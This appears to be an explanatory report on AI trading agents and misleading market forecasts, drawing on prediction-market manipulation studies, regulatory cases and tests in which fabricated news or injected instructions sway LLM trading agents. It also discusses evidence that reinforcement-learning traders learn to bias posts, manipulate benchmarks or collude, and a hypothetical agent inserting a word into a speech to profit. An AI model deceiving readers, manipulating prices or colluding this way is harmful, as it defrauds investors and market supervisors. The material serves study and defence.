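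Traders can also misreport their forecasts when they influence the event. In Chakraborty and Das's *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), two people, Alice and Bob, trade a contract and then vote on what it pays. It pays $1 if both vote yes, 50 cents if they split, and nothing if both vote no. Alice trades first, starting from a price of 50 cents. If Bob is likely enough to trade after her, she moves the price to either 80 or 20 cents, whatever her exact estimate.

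At 80 cents, Bob does as well by pushing the price up to $1 and voting yes as by betting against Alice. With b at $1,000, Alice makes $470 and Bob makes $223. Together they make $693, the most this market maker can lose. Anyone who read the 80 cents as Alice's estimate would be wrong, because she chose it to make cooperation worthwhile for Bob. Under another common scoring rule, this can happen even if Bob has only about a 5% chance of trading.

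### How long a distorted price lasts

Researchers disagree about whether manipulators can keep a price wrong for long. Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested this in a laboratory in 2006, using an asset with three possible payouts. They told half the traders one of the two wrong payouts and told the other half the other wrong payout, so the group had enough information to work out the actual payout. In some sessions they also paid certain traders extra if the price was higher. Those traders offered more for the asset, but the others adjusted the prices they would accept, and the market was as accurate as it was without the extra payments.

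In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) model a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. The other traders allow for the target they expect on average, so that average has no effect on the price. The remaining uncertainty about the target gives people who know the true probability more chances to profit. This leads more people to research the question, which can make the price more accurate on average.

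FutureSearch's system spent $8 researching one question. The expected profit of $223 in the earlier example would easily cover that cost, but the $5 profit from correcting a push to 55 cents would not. Cheap AI forecasts should therefore make large distortions harder to sustain, but small ones may persist.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found that small distortions can last for months. They ran an experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users bet with mana, a currency they could donate to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. In each market, they randomly chose to push the price up or down five percentage points or leave it alone. Random assignment let them use the untouched markets to estimate what prices would have been without the manipulation.

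The pushes created a gap of ten points between the average prices in the "up" and "down" groups. It shrank over time, but slowly:

| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

A single trade was still moving the average price by nearly three points two months later. Busier markets recovered faster. In the week after the trade, prices went 33% of the way back in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. Recovery was also faster when Metaculus had the same question (47% against 23%), probably because traders could compare the price with another estimate. But this difference could be due to chance, since only about 9% of the markets were on Metaculus.

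These markets were small, with 27 traders on average. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where the push would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, and almost nobody would research a question for a share of $2. But automated traders already did much of the trading on Manifold, and they didn't remove the distortions either.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the earlier experiment, but the effect was still there on every day they measured, up to six days later. They suspect a real manipulator could do better by trading repeatedly in the same market and varying the size of their trades.

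A simulation by Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford and elsewhere, seems more reassuring. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* describes a simulated market with 100 well-informed traders and a "whale", a trader with far more money than the others. The whale always valued the contract at 60 cents, although its true value started at about 50. The whale needed roughly 40% of the market's money, or 67 times as much as the average trader, to cause an error that Smart and colleagues considered meaningful.

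That threshold is less reassuring than it sounds because, according to their formula, the lasting error in the price equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in its valuation. A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation ten points too high raises the price by four points, slightly less than Rasooly and Rozzi's initial push. A whale that bet as if the event were certain would be wrong by 50 points, so it could cause the same error with only 8% of the money. The simulated whale has no reason to bet so aggressively, because Smart and colleagues did not give it a second position or a decision to influence.

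The studies disagree partly because their traders had different information. The laboratory traders had clues that together revealed the answer, and the simulated traders received fresh evidence about the true probability in every round. Many of the Manifold questions were about politics, war or the progress of AI, where a trader who saw the price rise from 40 to 45 cents would have had little basis for calling 45 wrong. Some traders probably took the new price as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, prices don't recover at all if traders adopt the market price as their belief.

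The Oxford simulation also let traders copy the price. When a whale had 30% of the money, a little copying barely changed how fast the price recovered, but when the other traders relied entirely on the price, it became unstable and recovered more slowly. Racetrack odds, by contrast, may recover quickly. In a 1998 study that Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes, perhaps because bettors broadly agreed on what the odds should be.

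Sample size matters too. Prices on Manifold moved for many reasons, so a three-point distortion in one market would be nearly invisible. Rasooly and Rozzi could detect it only by averaging over hundreds of markets. An agent that trades in hundreds of small markets could therefore distort many of them without leaving convincing evidence in any single one.

Suspicion of manipulation can do damage by itself. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which people acting as managers used market prices to make decisions. When they suspected manipulation, they relied too little on the prices and made worse choices, even if there was no manipulation. Their caution would protect a company from the rival supplier described above, but it would also make a market that nobody is manipulating less useful.

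### Contracts on what people say or do

The risk of manipulation is especially clear when one person can decide how a contract pays out. On 22 September 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator that oversees exchanges such as Kalshi, issued an advisory on "mention markets". According to *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts* (2026), these include contracts on whether someone will say a certain word, attend an event or interact with another person. Tupikova (2026) reported in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* that exchanges must now make a stronger case before listing them.

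Prediction markets allow several kinds of misconduct, only one of which requires a misleading forecast. Suppose an AI agent drafts a chief executive's speech, and a contract pays $1 if the speech includes the word "tariff". The agent is using inside information if it buys the contract because it has seen the word in the draft. It is influencing the outcome if it adds the word to make the contract pay. It is distorting a forecast if it knows the word is in the draft but publicly predicts that the executive won't say it, to lower the price before it buys.

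Gabriel Perez, a former White House teleprompter operator, is an example of the first. He used advance access to President Trump's speeches to bet on Kalshi about which words Trump would use. Renshaw reported for Reuters on 28 August that the CFTC had ordered Perez to repay $107,539 in profits and pay a $65,000 penalty. Trades like these may be unlawful, but they tend to make the price more accurate, because the trader buys the contracts that are going to pay out. In a request for comment that Mondaq summarised, the CFTC asked how to balance the more reliable prices that informed traders can bring against unfairness and the risk of manipulation.

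A trader can also make a price look accurate by influencing the outcome, for example by pushing a contract to 90 cents and then making the event happen. The forecast that led a company to cancel its factory looked accurate in the same way. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) treats this "structural risk" separately from the misuse of confidential information.

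The case closest to a misleading forecast involved George Santos, a former congressman who bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February 2026. The CFTC said he posted about what he should wear while holding contracts that would pay if he went. "Within hours of the post, the price of the Yes position rose", according to the CFTC's account in The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*, and he then sold at a profit. He also reportedly bet that he would not attend, while saying in a video he posted the day before the speech that he would. The Defiant, citing other news outlets, reported that the price of "yes" peaked at about 76 cents before he failed to appear.

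Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and accept a three-year trading ban. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* explains that the CFTC's earlier prediction market cases had focused on insider trading, which didn't fit here because he was trading on his own information. The CFTC instead relied on his misleading posts and his control over the event. An AI agent that forecasts interest rates has no such control, so the case is only a partial guide to how regulators would treat it. (A later section covers the law on published statements.)

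The case was also unusually easy to detect. Kalshi knew who Santos was, his posts were public, and he profited from the contract he was posting about. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi flagged the trades and referred them to regulators.

Polymarket has a harder job, because its users trade under pseudonyms. In 2024 it traced a $45 million bet on Donald Trump to a French national. The bet had temporarily pushed up Trump's odds, and Smart and colleagues use it as an example of trading by a whale. But its size alone can't show whether the trader wanted to move the price or simply expected Trump to win. To tell, an investigator would want to know whether the trader had other holdings that gained from the higher odds.

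An exchange usually can't see what a trader does on other exchanges. In the earlier example, the agent expected to lose $223 on one exchange and gain $300 on another. The first exchange would see a customer who overpaid for some contracts, and the second would see one who sold after a price rise. Neither would have much reason to call a regulator unless someone compared the two accounts.

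## Checking whether other traders would act on the forecast

An agent earns nothing from a misleading forecast if nobody trades on it. In the payoff formula, readers' trades close a fraction w of the gap between the current price and the forecast. The 10% used for w in the earlier example was an assumption. Market reactions to false news reports give some idea of how strongly real markets can respond, and tests on LLM trading agents show how readily these programs act on misleading text.

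### False news that moved real prices

Shortly after 1 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell 0.8% in moments, according to Quartz. The fall temporarily erased $136.5 billion, according to Reuters data in Daily Maverick. The AP disowned the post within minutes, and the index ended the day up 1.04%, according to IBTimes UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets*. The story never appeared on the AP's news wire, so traders who checked there before selling would have had a reason to wait.

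A false headline caused a much larger move on 7 April 2025. It said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs on every country except China. The S&P 500 swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. *The false tariff headline that sent stocks on a $2 trillion ride* (Pitcher and Simonetti, 2025) reports that shares gained and then lost $2.4 trillion in value in just over half an hour. The headline was apparently an honest mistake. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces it to one person's misreading of a comment by Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser.

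The headline looked better supported as it spread. According to PolitiFact, CNBC repeated the claim, which had been circulating on X, in an on-screen caption, and Reuters then published a story that credited CNBC. Someone who saw all three might have counted three sources when there was only one. CNBC's reporters said repeatedly that the White House had not confirmed the news, and the network corrected the claim within about 20 minutes.

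It isn't clear who did most of the trading. Pitcher and Simonetti point to high-frequency strategies that react to headlines in seconds. Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* (2025) suggests that funds and other institutions drove the rally while few people were offering to trade. Both could be true. Each order moves the price more in a thin market, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that the market would respond the same way on a calm day.

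We can't calculate w from either event, because neither false report named a price. In the 2025 episode, the S&P 500 rose about 8.5% from its low. If investors thought a real tariff pause would justify a 12% rise, their trades closed about 70% of the gap, but only 43% if they thought it would justify a 20% rise. A forecast of $23 for a $20 share makes w easier to calculate, because the gap is known to be $3.

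Forecasts can also mislead for longer than false news. The White House could deny the tariff report within minutes, but nobody can show that a forecast of a 60% chance of a rate cut is wrong before the central bank meets, and perhaps not even then. A misleading forecast will probably move prices less than a shocking headline, but its effect could last longer, as the small distortions on Manifold did.

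### AI-written posts about shares

How readers respond to a forecast also depends on where it appears. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha, which publishes investors' analysis of shares, with those on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum popular with speculators.

On Seeking Alpha, AI-assisted posts tended to be analytical, and shares they were positive about tended to do better afterwards. Small investors' trades also became more informative about later prices, and bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell, were narrower. Dealers tend to widen spreads when they fear trading with someone who knows more than they do.

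AI-assisted posts on WallStreetBets were more emotional, and their mood tended to spread. Trading volume then rose, prices swung more widely, and returns became more lottery-like, meaning that a few shares gain a great deal and most do not.

These are associations, so they don't show that AI caused either pattern. Different people use the two sites, and AI use on WallStreetBets rose after surges in buying by small investors, so some posts may have been a reaction to a price rise already under way. An investigator who credited the whole rise to the posts would overestimate w. The results on Seeking Alpha are also a reason not to treat AI authorship as a sign of manipulation.

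### From reading a forecast to changing a trade

When the readers are AI agents, researchers can break their response into three stages. An agent first has to find the forecast and use it in its reasoning. It then has to place a different order than it otherwise would have. Finally, enough orders have to point the same way to move the price. A high w requires all three stages, but most tests cover only the first two.

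Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, measured the first two stages separately. They ran a Bitcoin trading agent on 60 days of data from 2023, with and without false items among the news it could search. They do not name the agent's language model. False items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved but changed only about 16 of its 60 decisions to buy, sell or hold (27%). When the false items were generated another way, they made up 73% of what it retrieved but changed only nine decisions.

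Even 16 may be too high for an outside forecaster, because part of the test altered the agent's own instructions to bias its reasoning. Someone who only publishes text can't normally do that. Without that part, about 14 decisions changed.

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the first stage. They built a team of GPT-4o-mini agents to trade Apple shares, using data from November 2021. Three analysts read social media, news and company accounts, and a coordinator combined their views. The researchers then made between 15% and 75% of the social media posts hostile to Apple, and measured how far each agent's forecast moved from what it would have been without this change.

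With 15% hostile posts, the social media analyst's forecast fell by 0.78 on the system's own scale. With 75%, it fell by 1.41, so five times as many hostile posts less than doubled the effect. The coordinator's forecast fell by only 0.41 and 0.59, because it also received input from two analysts that hadn't read the posts. The team's return for the month was 0.6 percentage points lower with the fewest hostile posts and 4.4 points lower with the most. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm. The same pattern appeared with another model, Qwen2.5-7B.

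*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) is the largest test of whether agents change their trades. It covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 US shares, mostly by an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Fabricated news changed 62% of its decisions. Text containing orders to the agent changed only 14%, probably because the orders conflicted with the agent's existing goal, whereas it was supposed to act on news. Chance doesn't explain the changes, since the agent made the same decision every time in 150 repeat runs without any false item.

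The rate varied widely between shares, from 34% of decisions on Microsoft to 87% on Amazon. The agent was also easier to sway when it had no plan to trade. False items changed 68% of decisions on shares it would have left alone, compared with 48% on shares it was about to buy.

Most of these items were false facts rather than forecasts, and opinions seem to have influenced the agent less. In a separate set of 990 runs, a false report that an analyst had downgraded the share, the item most like a forecast, changed 40% of decisions. Vague claims about the market's mood changed 26%. Those two figures are probably a better guide than the 62% to how the agent would treat a misleading forecast, though neither involved a forecaster with a strong record.

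Returns are a poor measure of whether an agent was misled. In Yan, Mei and colleagues' *TradeTrap* (2025), an agent that chose its own research tools traded a technology-heavy set of about 100 large Nasdaq shares for a month. It made 11.59% with real news and 5.26% with fake news. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, made 5.83% with fake news, and Yan and colleagues describe it as fairly stable. But they report no run of that agent with real news added, and it made only 0.91% in a clean run elsewhere in the paper, so it is unclear whether fake news helped it, hurt it or made no difference.

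In some tests, the misled agents made more money. Liu and colleagues' agent returned 23.5% without false items, 22.3% with false items generated by their own method, and between 40% and 53% with those from three rival methods. Wang and Saxena found that agents steadily fed false good news ended up $1,309 ahead on average, from a starting balance of $10,000, because they bought more shares in a rising market. A supervisor who looks for victims only among readers who lost money could therefore miss many people who acted on a misleading forecast.

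### Defences on the reader's side

Using a better model only partly protects a trader. With a selection of the strongest false items, Wang and Saxena changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. In another comparison, false items presented as ordinary headlines changed 46% to 72% of decisions by four models from three companies. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may do better.

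Test results also depend on how the false item is presented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the researchers labelled the item as adversarial, but changed it 46% of the time when the item looked like any other headline. A developer who tests an agent only with labelled examples could wrongly conclude that it is immune.

Splitting the work between several agents can help a great deal, depending on how they share it. Wang and Saxena compared four arrangements on eight shares:

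| How the agents share the work | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent decides alone | 75% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who briefs the trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately, and an aggregator briefs the trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds before the trader decides | 74% |

The debate was no better than a single agent because the analysts convinced each other of the false story, and the trader then saw three analysts who agreed. When the analysts reported separately, the aggregator compared their views and passed on a more cautious summary.

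Sua and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Hostile posts reduced the return of a single agent that read everything by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points. The loss was at most 1.3 points when one coordinator looked only for reasons to buy, another looked only for reasons to sell, and a third weighed the two. The test covered only one stock in one month, so the order of the results is more trustworthy than their size.

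In every run of every multi-agent arrangement that Wang and Saxena tested, the false story appeared in at least one agent's notes, even when the trader ignored it. An investigator who finds the forecast in an agent's logs therefore knows that it reached the agent, but not that it changed the trade. To find out whether it did, the investigator would have to run the same agent again without the forecast and compare the orders.

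An agent can also check what it reads against past prices. When Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent price movements and of what had followed similar periods, the share of retrieved items that were false fell from 69% to 42%. The number of decisions changed by false items fell from 16 to 11, though a difference that small could be luck. Telling an agent to trade cautiously may also help. On five shares, Wang and Saxena found that false items changed 70% of decisions when they told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when they told it to be conservative.

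Filtering out suspicious text is less promising, because a false report can read exactly like a true one. Wang and Saxena suggest looking for confirmation from independent sources and limiting how much any single unverified item can change an agent's holdings, though they tested neither. An agent that waits for confirmation may miss the profit from genuine news. Forecasts are usually less urgent, so a reader could cheaply get a second opinion from another AI forecaster before trading on the first.

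### When many agents make the same mistake

One misled agent rarely moves a price. Wang and Saxena's agent typically put about $16,000 of its $20,000 into a trade after reading false good news, enough to buy 800 of the $20 shares in the earlier example. If buying 1,000 shares raises the price by a tenth of a cent, 375 such agents would have to spend $6 million in total to produce the example's 30-cent rise. About 940 agents would have to read the forecast if 40% of readers buy, and nearly 4,200 if only 9% do.

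These numbers are plausible. Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com now offer customers some form of AI agent for their accounts, according to Wang and Saxena. But the calculation holds only if the agents tend to trade in the same direction. If half of those that reacted bought and half sold, their orders would cancel out.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied how much agents' mistakes overlap. Suppose each of N agents makes errors with variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then:

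ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N

Adding more agents shrinks the second term, because independent mistakes cancel out, but not the first. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each decision that the gap between price and fair value didn't explain. The variance of that part was 0.021 for a single model, and 0.010 would remain however many models they averaged. If the errors had been independent, averaging 100 models would have cut the variance to about 0.0002.

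The overlap was larger between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. A supervisor therefore can't assume that agents from different companies will react independently to the same forecast. But the evidence is fairly thin, because the 21 pairs that Ross and colleagues compared all came from seven models.

They also ran the only one of these five tests in which agents' orders could move a price. In a simulated market for one asset, the fair value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The researchers gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every agent saw an estimate of the fair value and the same eight pieces of market commentary.

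With neutral commentary, the agents kept the price closer to fair value than the random traders did, and every order they placed pushed the price toward fair value. In the other version, all eight comments said the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. With those comments, when every trader was an LLM agent, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price toward fair value.

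This is the closest of the five tests to a misleading forecast, because the comments disputed a valuation instead of inventing an event. It is also an extreme case, because the comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and included an instruction, and in the worst result every trader in the market had read them.

Real markets also have arbitrageurs, who profit by correcting wrong prices. If 375 agents push a $20 share to $20.30, someone who knows it is still worth $20 can sell 300,000 shares on the way back down and make about $45,000. Ross and colleagues' market had no such traders, and the other four tests replayed historical prices that no order could change. Leaving out other traders could also make the effect look too small, because some buy whenever a price is rising and would raise it further.

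The agents in the five tests weren't told what positions the publisher held, and none of the tests varied its past accuracy, so the results don't show how readers would learn to discount a biased source. They are more useful for estimating how agents first respond to an unfamiliar source than for estimating w after a forecaster has repeatedly misled the same readers.

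## Judging whether a trading agent would learn to mislead

An agent may never publish a misleading forecast, even if it would be profitable and readers would act on it. Whether it does depends on how it comes to choose its words. This could happen in at least three ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

In learned reward-seeking, training strengthens the actions that earned the most reward, and some of them happen to mislead readers. The agent doesn't need a concept of a reader for this to happen. In instructed deception, a person or another program tells the agent what impression to give, and it complies. In planned deception, the agent works out that a false statement would help it reach a goal, so it makes one.

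An investigator can find instructed deception in the agent's prompts, if the operator kept them. Learned reward-seeking may leave no stated purpose, only a pattern in what the agent publishes and when. Planned deception may appear in the agent's written reasoning. An agent could plan to deceive even if it has never profited from misleading anyone, because a large language model's training data already includes descriptions of pump-and-dump schemes.

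### A trader that chose the mood of its posts

The most direct test of learned reward-seeking so far is a simulated stock market with social media. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading program control over the mood of its own posts and let another trader read them.

The simulated exchange replayed every order from five real days of Nasdaq trading in eight companies and one fund that tracks the S&P 500. The programs' orders went into the same order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell), so they could move the price.

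The main trader learned by reinforcement learning and acted about every 30 seconds. Each time, it received its own holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book, and produced two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell, with holdings capped at 1,000 shares in either direction. The second, between −1 and 1, set the mood of its next post.

Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, wrote the trader's post. Byrd's software turned the second number into words such as "extremely negative" and prompted Llama to write as an opinionated stock analyst who felt that way and had just seen the latest orders.

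The reader was a simpler program that traded on the sentiment of the feed. About once a minute it took a random sample of posts, and a separate language model labelled each one positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence score. The reader added up the scores for each label and traded in the direction of the label with the highest total. Llama also wrote most of the posts in the feed, basing them on the real orders.

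Byrd rewarded the main trader for the percentage change in the value of its portfolio and gave it no other instruction. The trader had no information about what its second number did and never saw the feed, so it could discover that posting mattered only by trying different moods and seeing how its profit changed.

The training method makes this possible because it gives an action credit for later gains. Roughly, the trader estimates:

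value of an action = reward now + 0.99 × value of what follows

Suppose the trader holds 1,000 shares and publishes an upbeat post. The post earns nothing immediately, but a minute later the reader buys and the price rises five cents, which gains the trader $50. Because the gain comes two actions after the post, it adds 0.99 × 0.99 × $50, or about $49, to the estimated value of choosing an upbeat mood. (Byrd's rewards were percentages, but they work the same way.) If this happens often enough, the trader will tend to publish upbeat posts when it owns shares and gloomy ones when it is short.

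The same formula gives the trader almost no reason to protect its reputation. It takes about 780 actions in a full trading day, and 0.99^780 is about 0.0004, so a dollar lost tomorrow because readers trust it less counts for about 0.04 cents today. R in the payoff formula would therefore be close to zero, even if the agent's owner cared a great deal about being believed.

Byrd compared the two programs trading alone, trading in the same market without posts from the main trader, and trading with them. These are average profits over the nine symbols, for a session of one hour:

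| Set-up | Main trader | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Each trades alone | $518 | $11 |
| Both trade, main trader doesn't post | $533 | −$17 |
| Both trade, main trader posts | $803 | −$20 |

The main trader's average profit rose by $270, or about 50%, with posting. Profit rose for seven of the nine symbols and fell for Google and Palantir. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to use its posts to influence the reader's trades to its own advantage.

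### How far to trust the extra profit

The $270 could be luck, because profits varied widely between trials. With Nvidia shares, for example, the trader's results without posting ranged from a loss of $3,633 to a gain of $3,656.

Byrd doesn't report a significance test, but the published tables allow a rough one. The calculation here is not Byrd's, and it assumes that the 180 trials in each set-up were independent and split evenly, with 20 for each symbol. If s is the standard deviation of profit for a symbol in one set-up, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

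√(sum of all 18 values of s² ÷ (9² × 20)) ≈ $197

The gain is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. If posting made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 17% of the time. A 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $116 to a gain of $657. Byrd would have needed about 380 trials in each set-up for a gain of $270 to reach two standard errors.

Seven rises out of nine is also weak evidence, since at least seven of nine coin flips come up heads 9% of the time. The medians support Byrd's conclusion better, because median profit rose for eight of the nine symbols, and at least eight of nine coin flips come up heads only 2% of the time. But shares tend to rise and fall together, so the nine symbols are not separate tests, and it is easy to find one favourable measure after looking at several.

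Assuming that the trials are independent could make the result look too strong or too weak. There were only 45 combinations of stock and day, so several trials must have used the same price history. If both set-ups used the same days, comparing them day by day would remove much of the variation and might give a clearer answer. Byrd's tables give only a summary for each stock, so readers can't make that comparison.

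Some of the noise in Nvidia's results may come from whether the trader bet in the right direction. The best and worst results are a gain and a loss of almost the same size, as they would be if the trader had held its maximum of 1,000 shares, long or short, while the price moved by about $3.65. If so, switching from the wrong direction to the right one would improve a trial's result by about $7,300. Posting raised Nvidia's average by $521, and one or two such switches among 20 trials would be enough to do that, whatever the posts said.

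Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data the trader had trained on. In the experiment without a reader, average profit fell from $518 to $20 when the trader was tested on a half-hour from later the same day, a drop of more than 90% even after adjusting for the shorter session. Byrd didn't run this check on the trader that posted, so there is no evidence that its way of choosing moods would have worked on unfamiliar data.

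It isn't obvious where the extra $270 came from either. Sharing a market with the main trader had already cost the reader $28 before any posts, and the reader's average loss then grew by only about $2.50, so the money didn't come mainly from the reader. It may have come from the replayed orders, if the reader's buying let the main trader sell to them at higher prices. On 1,000 shares, that would take an extra 27 cents a share. Replayed orders can't change when the price moves, whereas real traders might have adjusted theirs.

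The main trader's posts were also heavily outnumbered. It wrote about two a minute, while Byrd sampled 100 real orders a minute to generate the rest of the feed. If the reader sampled all posts equally, the trader's made up at most 2% of what it read. That could change the winning mood only when the other posts were nearly tied.

Other features of the simulation made manipulation easier than it would be in practice. The reader never learned to distrust the feed, however much it lost. Byrd suggests replacing the reader with a trader that learns, to find out how much manipulation would make that trader ignore the posts. In the earlier test of LLM advisers, a receiver that could learn cancelled out a constant exaggeration.

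Byrd's results are suggestive evidence that a profit-maximising trader can learn to use posts this way, but much weaker evidence about how much it would gain. Repeating the experiment with posts of random mood would show whether the trader's choice of mood mattered or just the fact that it posted.

### Whether the posts were lies

Even if the trader learned to influence the reader, it may not have published misleading forecasts. It never produced a private estimate of the share's value, so an investigator could infer its view only from its orders. If it posted upbeat forecasts while buying, the posts would match that view. Byrd doesn't report how often the posts contradicted the trades.

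Some posts were false for a different reason. The main trader had chosen their mood, but the made-up facts came from Llama. One post said that traders had sold 10,000 Apple shares in minutes, which Byrd found had not happened, and accused other traders of a pump-and-dump. Another said its author was betting on a fall while waiting for the price to bounce, which makes no sense.

So the system combined learned reward-seeking with instructed deception, or something close to it. The trader learned which moods were profitable and Llama wrote what the software prompted it to write, so neither part needed to plan a fraud. A developer who examined either part alone would find only an ordinary writing assistant following its prompt or a program that outputs two numbers.

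A developer who trains a trader only on recorded prices would probably not see this behaviour. Recorded traders can't respond to a post, so the post never earns a reward. Byrd's trader could learn the behaviour because the simulation included a reader who could respond. An agent that keeps learning after release would also have readers, who could be people with real money.

### Learning to mislead through prices

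Before Byrd's experiment, trading programs had already learned to mislead others without using posts. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman showed in 2023 that a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. A benchmark is a published figure, often an average of recent prices, used to calculate what other contracts pay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes the agent's behaviour as misleading others about market conditions.

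Suppose a trader holds contracts that pay $1,000 more for every cent that the benchmark rises. If it overpays by $500 on a few trades and this raises the benchmark by a cent, it makes $500. Anyone who uses the benchmark as a guide to what the asset is worth gets a wrong answer, although the trader has made no statement. (The next section covers spoofing, which trading programs have also learned.)

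A more elaborate scheme requires several traders to act over a longer period. Itay Goldstein, who co-wrote the earlier model of the short seller and the cancelled investment, has studied this with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Their first set of simulations, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

A Q-learning trader keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each action in each situation. After every trade, it blends the latest result into the estimate. If the estimated payoff for buying after good news is $100, the latest such purchase yields $200, and new results get a weight of 10%, the estimate rises to $110. The trader usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

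In the simulations, informed traders using this method learned to hold back. If they had all traded aggressively on their information, they would have competed away one another's profits. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that they learned this profitable restraint for two different reasons, depending on how noisy the market was.

When there was little noise, the traders learned that trading aggressively was unprofitable because it would push the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot of noise, they rarely traded aggressively again after a few unlucky losses. Goldstein calls the second pattern "artificial stupidity". An investigator couldn't tell from the profits alone which had happened.

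The noisy case also matters to developers who test an agent for misleading forecasts, because one honest training run is weak evidence that the next will be honest. If the agent's first few misleading forecasts happen to lose money, it may stop making them, even though they would be profitable on average. Another copy with better luck could learn to keep making them.

The follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), gave the traders the ability to plan. It modelled a market with a few informed speculators, arbitrageurs with limited means to correct the price, and trend-followers, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

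Suppose good news makes a $20 share worth $21. The speculators buy together, paying about $21 on average and pushing the price to $22. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, taking the price to $23. The speculators then sell for about $22 on average as the price falls back to $21. They make about $1 a share, mostly from trend-followers who bought near the top. Without trend-followers, the speculators' own selling would tend to cancel the effect of their buying, as Jarrow pointed out.

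Speculators face two problems in sustaining such a plan. Once the price is far too high, each one wants to sell before the others do. And if one cheats before the price has risen much, the others have little means of punishing it. Dou and colleagues found that the planning programs solved both problems with a more complicated version of the threshold rule, without communicating or sharing any intention to manipulate the market.

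They settled on these bubbles when trend-following was strong. Simple Q-learning traders, which only react to past results, behaved differently. According to Goldstein, adding planning lets a program anticipate how the market will develop and act accordingly.

These traders never published a forecast, so the study is only indirect evidence about misleading forecasts. But the difference between reacting and planning probably matters for forecasters too. An agent that builds trust with a hundred accurate forecasts and then exploits it with a false one has to wait for its profit. A program that values only profits in the next few minutes is unlikely to discover that strategy, though it could still learn to exaggerate when doing so is immediately profitable.

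Goldstein argues that experiments on AI traders carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because the programs can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. That is reasonable for a program that consists of a table of payoffs, but it doesn't make the rest of the simulated market realistic. Real trend-followers may learn from their losses or run out of money, and real arbitrageurs may have more money than simulated ones. The argument also may not hold for LLM agents, because some of them output text identifying a situation as a likely test.

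### What central banks fear

The Bank of England has given similar warnings about what could happen, not about manipulation it has observed. Its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* considered a scenario in which firms let advanced trading models act with more autonomy. Such models might learn that market stress increases their profits and then act to make that stress more likely. They might also collude or otherwise manipulate markets "without the human manager's intention or awareness".

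In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets depend on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). His warning is an informed official's judgment about risk and doesn't add a case to the evidence.

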